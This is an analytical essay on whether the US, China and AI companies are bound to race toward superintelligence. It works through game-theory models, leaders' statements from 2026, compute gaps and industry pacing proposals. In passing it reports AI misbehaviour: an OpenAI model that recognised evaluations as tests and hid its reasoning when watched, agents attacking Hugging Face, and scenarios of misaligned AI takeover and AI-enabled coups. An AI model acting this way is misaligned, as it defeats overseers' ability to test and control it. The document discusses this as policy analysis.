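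### How long a lead would have to last

ChinaTalk estimates that China trails by about six or seven months in AI. If AI made military research ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal roughly six years of ordinary progress. That is a large edge, but only about half the time needed to build the first Columbia-class submarine, so the rival would probably learn to design the new weapons while the leader was still building them. If research became a hundred times as fast, the same lead would equal about 58 years. Much of the dispute over whether a short lead could be decisive is about how much AI would speed up research, and whether it would speed up manufacturing too.

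Most evidence about factories favours those who doubt that a lead in AI would give one state decisive military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that states can quickly turn AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm depends on thousands of decisions about production, training and tactics, made by people with different goals. He suspects that whichever country uses AI to reform its arms industry will gain the most militarily.

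The leading state could try to make a brief lead permanent by stopping its rivals' AI projects before they caught up. If the rival were China or the United States, that might mean attacking a nuclear power, so the leading state would first need a way to prevent or withstand nuclear retaliation. It would also have to be willing to attack. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

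A lead in AI could give one state decisive military power, but having the best model would not be enough. The state would also need to speed up both research and production enormously, keep control of its AI, hide its most important work, and overcome whatever its rivals did to protect their nuclear forces.

### The case against racing for it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a country's own interest even if a decisive advantage is within reach. They describe several ways AI might kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: war, takeover by a misaligned AI, a small group using an obedient AI to seize power, rapid change causing society to collapse, and people gradually handing control to machines. Technical work on AI's goals addresses only takeover by a misaligned AI. The other dangers also call for laws, treaties and institutions, which people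 cannot build much faster just because AI has improved.

Racing also weakens safety research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Tests become much less useful, because a developer that cannot stop without falling behind gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.

Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety work as well. They add that a delay would postpone cures and wealth. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers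 speed itself the danger, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but a race gives each side strong reasons to hide its work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. But a government that is uncertain may still race if it thinks losing would be bad enough. The harm from losing depends on the size of the winner's advantage, which also matters in game-theory models such as those in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*.

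### Why belief matters as much as truth

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless may race, sabotage the rival's data centres or start a war while it still can. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than how close AGI really is. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war if they thought their country's survival was at stake.

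Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one permanently behind in AI, to explain how the expected pace of change affects this choice. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it can live with the result and would lose a war. If it expects its rival to make a sudden, decisive gain, attacking early may seem less harmful than waiting. A country that believes it has time to respond is therefore less likely to strike. But scientists might be able to make important discoveries inside a data centre with few visible signs, and a rival that cannot see what is happening may assume that a decisive gain is close.

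Fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that an enemy can find all of a country's missiles may weaken deterrence. The country might put its forces on higher alert and treat an ambiguous signal as an attack. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

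But a government that expects its rival to reach AGI first will not necessarily use force. Mueller points out that China might be happy to let the United States lead and then copy its methods, in which case an attack would destroy the research that China hoped to use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could use a privately built AGI effectively. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for the possibility of not winning through a strategy called AGI Rideout, which involves making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If these preparations worked, they would reduce the fear of coming second and the temptation to attack early.

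### What leaders say about winning

American leaders often talk as if the AI race will have only one winner. When a reporter asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Five days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He also indicated that the large US defence budget would not protect the country, the Straits Times reports. He concluded, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

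These remarks are weak evidence that either man expects a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense. Trump had said almost the same thing in an earlier interview about data centres, energy and AI's economic value, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Calls AI 'Bigger Than Oil' In the Race Against China*. Bessent seemed to be answering Americans who oppose data centres near their homes, and citing a threat from China is a useful way to argue against them.

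Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of a race with one winner. On 16 September Defence Minister Dong Jun warned against a "zero-sum mindset", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026). Ambassador Xie Feng said the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" together instead of engaging in an arms race (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026). At the White House later that month, President Xi Jinping said AI development should always remain under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). These statements are also weak evidence of China's intentions, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in cooperation, especially if it can persuade the leader to share technology or relax its export controls. Chinese officials were less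 friendly about American restrictions. A senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The governments' actions in September were less dramatic than their leaders' statements. After meeting Xi, Trump promised that America would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. A week after saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, Bessent told Congress that he wanted both innovation and safety, and supported more open American models. Anyone, including the Chinese armed forces, can download an open model. A government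 convinced that AI would decide its survival would probably not encourage open models unless it planned to keep its strongest ones secret.

Spending, secrecy and export controls are better evidence of policy than speeches. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that countries were not yet racing to AGI. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. They also cite a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no public evidence that China was racing to AGI. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who introduced the English edition of Di's *China's AI Strategy*, likewise thought that China's leaders seemed to favour practical uses of AI over superintelligence. However, this evidence might not reveal a secret military programme, and governments'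 plans may have changed as AI improved in 2026.

Even if Bessent spoke carelessly, his words could influence China's plans. Chinese officials who take him literally may conclude that the United States expects the winner to dominate the loser, and decide that China must not come second.

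## Are rival states bound to race?

A government that expects the loser of an AI race to be at the winner's mercy has a strong reason to race, whether or not a decisive lead is possible. But whether racing is the better choice also depends on how likely it is to end in catastrophe, how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, and what the government expects its rival to do. In game-theory models that use these factors and let states pause, restraint is stable if leaders take the danger seriously enough. In September 2026 the American president said publicly that he did not take it that seriously.

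### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two equally capable states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Winning is worth 1 to a state, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.85 and loses control of its AI with probability 0.15, causing a catastrophe worth −C to each state. If both race, they take less care, so the probability of catastrophe rises to 0.25. If there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

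Suppose a state expects its rival to pause. It gets 0.5 if it pauses too, and an average of 0.85 − 0.15C if it races, where C is the loss from a catastrophe. The two are equal when C is 0.35 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.33, so the state does better on average by racing if C is below that.

If a state expects its rival to race, pausing gives it −0.15C, because it cannot win but still shares in any catastrophe. Racing gives it half of 0.75, or 0.375, minus 0.25C. The two payoffs are equal when C is 3.75.

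| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.125 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −0.375 | Trust dilemma |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.875 | Pausing is always better |

Below 2.33, each state does better to race whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 3.75, each state does best to copy the other, as in a trust dilemma. Above 3.75, each state does better to pause even if its rival is racing, because racing too would mainly make a catastrophe more likely.

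In a trust dilemma, the worse a catastrophe would be, the less a state needs to trust its rival before pausing. If the harm from a catastrophe is 2.5, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 83% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 43% when the harm is 3, and to about 13% when it is 3.5.

The outcome of this example depends heavily on how bad a government thinks losing would be and how risky it thinks racing is. C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat, so a government that considers them equally bad has a C of zero and will race. If a government thinks a lone racer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 15%, it will race alone unless C is above 49. Two governments could therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still make opposite choices.

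### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition makes developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

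A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is close to zero, teams win by taking risks, and they end up taking no precautions.

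Surprisingly, teams can face a higher risk of disaster when they have more information. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, there is no risk if neither knows either team's capability, because both choose complete safety. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability gains only a little by cutting corners, because it probably isn't in a close race. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader can work out exactly how much safety it can maintain without losing the race. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks with safety, but a weak team can win only if the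 others are weak too.

More information can sometimes lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everyone's. Complete ignorance is still the safest, at 50%. Reducing enmity always helps. In the earlier case, halving it cuts the risk from 33% to 19% with private information, and from 42% to 23% with public information. Extra competitors usually increase the risk. Going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60% under complete ignorance.

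The United States and China know a good deal about each other's AI, because companies publish models and outsiders test them. That is closer to the model's dangerous case than to its safe one. Inspections would reveal how close the race is, but the model is a poor reason to refuse inspections that would make an agreement possible. Its teams have no way to agree to stop, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Their result is still a good reason to worry about what happens if an agreement collapses after each side has learned a lot about the other.

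At any enmity below 1, a team considers a disaster worse than losing to a rival. This fear makes the teams more careful, but it can't lead them all to stop, because in the model one of them always builds the AI.

### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman's argument centres on that fear. Advocates of a race to superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that together they make racing a mistake.

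The argument begins with the danger that China would attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike that it hoped would not start a larger war. China might hold back for three reasons. First, it might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. Second, it might not know about the project, but something so large is unlikely to stay secret. Third, it might expect to win, but that implies a race so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

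An American project that escaped attack could still lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat every army in the world would be very dangerous if nobody controlled it. The AI would also have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, so methods that controlled last month's system might fail on this month's.

Even a controllable superintelligence would threaten the country that built it. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled it would have the same overwhelming advantage at home as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory in the race could destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

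If racing is this dangerous, each state prefers joint restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state it leaves behind. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, apparently by mistake.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. Even quite unreliable verification could make a state that confident.

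The argument is strongest against people who want to race because they expect total dominance, since they can't easily dismiss the dangers that come with it. It is much weaker against a government that expects AI to bring large but gradual gains. Such a government has less reason to race, but also less to fear from racing.

The size of the payoffs is also disputable. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a cautious United States builds superintelligence anyway, but only because it treats Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A state that ranks the outcomes this way needs a lot of trust before it will hold back. And a leader who expected to control the winning system might see the concentration of power as a benefit.

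### Four strategic worlds

Critics of a moratorium argue that a state that stops alone lets its rival win. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. They built a model to find out when the critics' argument holds.

The model has a leading state and a following state. Four quantities determine what they do:

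- the capability gap, Δ, which is zero if the states are equal
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, in units of the value of winning
- technological uncertainty, σ, which is high if nobody can be sure what it takes to build superintelligence

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), so equal states each have a 50% chance. Racing makes a state faster. With σ at 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. But if a state that races wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

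Let Q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if C is above (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1. If it expects its rival to race, it should still pause when C is above (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × Q − 1.

For equal states with a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, in Trust, either a joint pause or a race is stable. Above 8.86, in Safe Harmony, both pause whatever each expects the other to do. The Trust range is much wider than in the invented example because joining a rival's race adds less danger here. It raises the risk of catastrophe from about 12% to 15%, compared with 15% to 25% in the example.

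The fourth world, Subversion, arises only between unequal states. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning safely, but the follower races, which raises its own chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Both states race below that range and pause above it. A clear lead therefore removes the problem of trust, but the follower may race anyway.

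Smaller stakes and greater uncertainty both make restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.59 to 0.81 and from 8.86 to 5.91. If the winner takes everything but the uncertainty, σ, doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16 instead, because extra speed is less likely to decide the race.

However, a "pause" in this model means taking every precaution, and one state still eventually wins, so it is closer to a temporary moratorium than to a permanent capability ceiling. A leader with an 88% chance of winning safely after a pause gives up very little by pausing. A permanent ceiling would remove that chance, so the leader would agree to one only if it feared catastrophe more or placed more value on the existing balance of power.

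### What the models leave out

All three models simplify the choice governments face. Katzke and Futerman's game and the moratorium model have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, but they expect more players would make a moratorium harder. Britain, France, Russia, India or a Gulf state might one day build superintelligence if better methods made it cheap enough. A pause that suited the United States and China would then depend on countries that had not agreed to it.

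The models also treat a state as one person with stable preferences. American presidents serve four-year terms, so the benefits of faster AI may arrive while they are in office and the harms after they leave. Domestic politics can also slow AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that both Republicans and Democrats were distancing themselves from data centres in an election year, as voters worried about farmland, water and electricity bills.

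Nobody can measure the payoffs. The 15% risk comes from opinion surveys, and even experts have no experience of superintelligence to draw on. Expressing extinction as a multiple of geopolitical victory is harder still. With the same equations, a C of 1 leads to a race and a C of 10 leads to a moratorium. The models are useful for showing which beliefs lead to which choices, but they cannot predict what the United States and China will do.

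States also choose repeatedly, while the moratorium model lets them choose only once. A government can pause for six months, see what its rival does and then decide again. That should make going first less frightening, provided that a state can't lose the race in six months. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a state might rationally pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of its rival. A pause might then be stable at first and break down later.

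The most serious omission is disagreement about the danger. In the moratorium model, C is a fact that both states know. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that leaders act on their own beliefs, and argue that concern is rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety tests with the government, but Trump revoked it when he returned to office in 2025. Public concern may eventually change a government's policy, but it is weak evidence of what current leaders believe.

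### How far behind China is

On general tests, the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that the United States had developed every leading model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months in late 2026.

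The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap might reach nine months, as the United States restricted access to rented chips and American companies made their models harder to distil. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Some of the difference from earlier rankings is due to a recent change in the firm's method.

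The race looks much closer by other measures. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the two countries' top models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford University's AI Index. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. Epoch AI also found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

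The gap between Chinese and American models also varies by task. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Models that score similarly on general tests can therefore still differ widely in a skill that armed forces want.

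The American lead in chips is much larger. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the American share at 74% of the world total. The most advanced chip that China is allowed to buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it has fewer advanced chips.

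Chinese companies partly make up for this by using their chips efficiently. Kumari cites data from the measurement company Larridin showing that some Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. This efficiency matters a great deal for commercial competition, but it would matter less in a race to superintelligence if the final stage required enormous computing power, because the United States could adopt the same methods and still have far more chips.

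### What a lead does to restraint

These figures are hard to convert into the capability gap in the moratorium model, because the value of a lead depends on how long the leader stops. A seven-month lead would cover a three-month pause but not a three-year one. Amodei made this point in his September essay, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. America's advantage in chips should last longer than its advantage in models, so if America stopped, China might need more than seven months to overtake it.

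Amodei therefore wants stricter chip controls to widen the United States' lead and give it room to slow down. The moratorium model supports half of this plan. When the states are equal, each will join a pause if the cost of catastrophe, C, is above 1.59. With a gap of 0.2, the leader will join at any value of C, but the follower will join only if C is above 3.56, because a state that expects to lose the race anyway has less to give up by risking catastrophe. Export controls might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

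The model probably exaggerates the effect on the follower, because it assumes that a reckless state can cause a catastrophe only if it wins the race. A desperate project might well lose control of a dangerous system without taking the lead, and its government would have to consider that risk. But the political difficulty is real. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States were also restricting China's access to computing power.

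A larger lead is also unlikely to make Washington feel secure. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian's explanation, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, is largely psychological. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. They often base this on Chinese strengths that have little to do with the most advanced models, or mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

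David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. A small lead seems too precious to risk, but a larger one might too. If Qian is right, the models make the leading state too relaxed, because a real government may decide it needs a larger lead each time it gets further ahead.

### Answers to the calls of September 2026

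Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Trump replied the next day. According to Superville and Tang, he argued that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" that he said were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but did not specify any. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the dangers.

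Trump thus gave two reasons for refusing: China might overtake the United States, and the dangers are not real. A verified agreement could address the first but not the second. If racing carried no risk of catastrophe in the worked example, two racing states would each get 0.5, the same as they get by pausing, so they would have no reason to negotiate. Anyone who wants Trump to agree to a pause would therefore first have to convince him that the dangers are real.

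His later remarks were mixed. Shortly before he met Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, not that he wanted to freeze AI's abilities. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

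Others in the American government disagree with him or have done little. After Meta's chief AI officer warned in November about losing control of superintelligence, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and inactive, and that major legislation or global cooperation seemed unlikely before a serious incident. Such an incident could quickly raise leaders' estimates of the risk, but it might also convince each government that the other's AI was the threat.

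China's government responded to Amodei's essay mainly as an attack on China. Asked about it on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These replies are weak evidence of whether China would accept a slowdown, because Amodei also urged the United States to keep advanced chips from China. A government could reject the chip controls and still want both countries to slow down.

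Other Chinese statements were more encouraging. The Los Angeles Times reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". His remark suggests more concern about the danger than Trump has expressed, but it also commits China to continued development. Talking about shared responsibility is also easy, especially for a country that is behind.

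None of these statements included an offer to pause if the other country did. Such an offer would be informative, because a state in a trust dilemma would want it accepted, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would intend to cheat. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Beijing would hold back if it trusted Washington or would race anyway.

Amodei himself doubts that governments could agree on a broad limit to the speed of AI development, because the incentive to break the agreement could be enormous. As Kumari describes his proposal, countries could start by banning certain dangerous uses, then test models for severe risks, set up a global standards body and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that breaking it would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage. In the moratorium model,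 a narrow agreement works because breaking it gives the winner only a small advantage. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September easily meets that condition, but it does not require either of them to slow down.

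## Are rival companies bound to race?

The race between companies should be easier to stop than the race between states, because Congress could order every American AI company to slow down on the same day, while no one can order both the United States and China to do so. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly supported a slowdown, and Anthropic delayed a major training run, which gives some idea of how much restraint companies will accept without a law.

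### Investors, customers and staff

A government in an arms race fears for its country's survival, while a company mainly fears losing money and people. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Even if all the companies agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to go first. In 2025 OpenAI updated its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

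Rodriguez expects the pressure to race to grow as AI does more of the research. At present, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival had thousands of AIs doing research around the clock, it might make several months' progress in that time.

A government can change these incentives by fining companies that release models early, but nobody can fine the United States or China like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each earn 10 if both wait three months before releasing a model. If only one waits, it earns 4 and its rival earns 14. If neither waits, each earns 7. Each company does better to release early whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of 5 for early release reverses this. A company whose rival waits now earns 9 by releasing early and 10 by waiting, and a company whose rival releases early earns 2 by doing the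 same and 4 by waiting.

Caution can also benefit a company, particularly in hiring. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He finds that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and calls this a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same.

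### Competition law

Companies could avoid a race by agreeing on a common pace, but competition law may forbid it. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, they would limit what customers could buy and perhaps keep prices up, much as a cartel does.

Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar claim.

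Amodei accepted in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies have more freedom to agree on how to test models than on how fast to improve them. Congress could exempt agreements on pace from antitrust law, as it has for some government-supervised voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation. It could also set the pace itself, so that companies wouldn't need an agreement.

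### Governments as customers

The government could set binding rules for all the companies, but it is also their customer. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Other suppliers have presumably noticed that a company that holds back can lose government work to its rivals.

Military demand also gives officials a reason to keep the commercial race going. If the armed forces use the same models as businesses, slowing the industry slows military progress. On the day of the White House accord, Trump said he would "never stifle" the technology and that America was "leading by a lot", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A president who takes this view is unlikely to sign the law that would free companies from having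 to race each other.

Company leaders repeat the argument. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that after the White House meeting, Amodei called it very important that, in Trump's words, "whoever wins AI wins", while insisting that the risks were real. But a government customer can also encourage care. Officials who fear that China will steal a model have good reason to demand better security before a company trains it, even if that delays the training.

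### Amodei's September proposal

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

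He had not supported the 2023 call for a six-month pause. Models then had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models give researchers enough to study that extra time is now worth having. This is a sensible answer to critics who ask what a slowdown is for, though it also implies that researchers need strong models before they can make them safe.

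His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside specialists, such as METR's, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, examine how it trains models and report incidents. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
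- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time. But TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him insisting that democracies keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would tighten chip controls, guard models against theft and act against unauthorised distillation. He is therefore asking American companies to slow down together only for as long as they stay ahead.

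### How his rivals responded

The same day, Sam Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Many of their staff already agreed. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan count more than 1,300 signatures on the employees' letter about pacing automated AI research, from every frontier company in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

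Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and emphasised each company's responsibility for its own products, the Associated Press reported. Both have commercial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, and a shared limit on the pace of development might keep Meta behind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them. Roussel and colleagues' model of states similarly suggests that a leader may be willing to pause while a follower keeps racing. Musk doesn't fit this pattern, but his supportive post didn't commit him to anything.

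OpenAI also paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before a limited release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. On 28 September it held back the next version, Astra 6.1, which had failed the company's internal safety standards. However, Rodriguez reports that outside testers had been unable to tell whether the original Astra was safe, because it recognised about half of their tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released it anyway, so the company was willing to accept a delay of a few weeks, but not one that lasted until its tests were reliable.

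The promise to admit evaluators has also proved hard to keep. Zvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Competition makes this worse, because someone who inspects both Anthropic and OpenAI learns the secrets of both.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including risks from hacking, biology or chemistry. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so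 should an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

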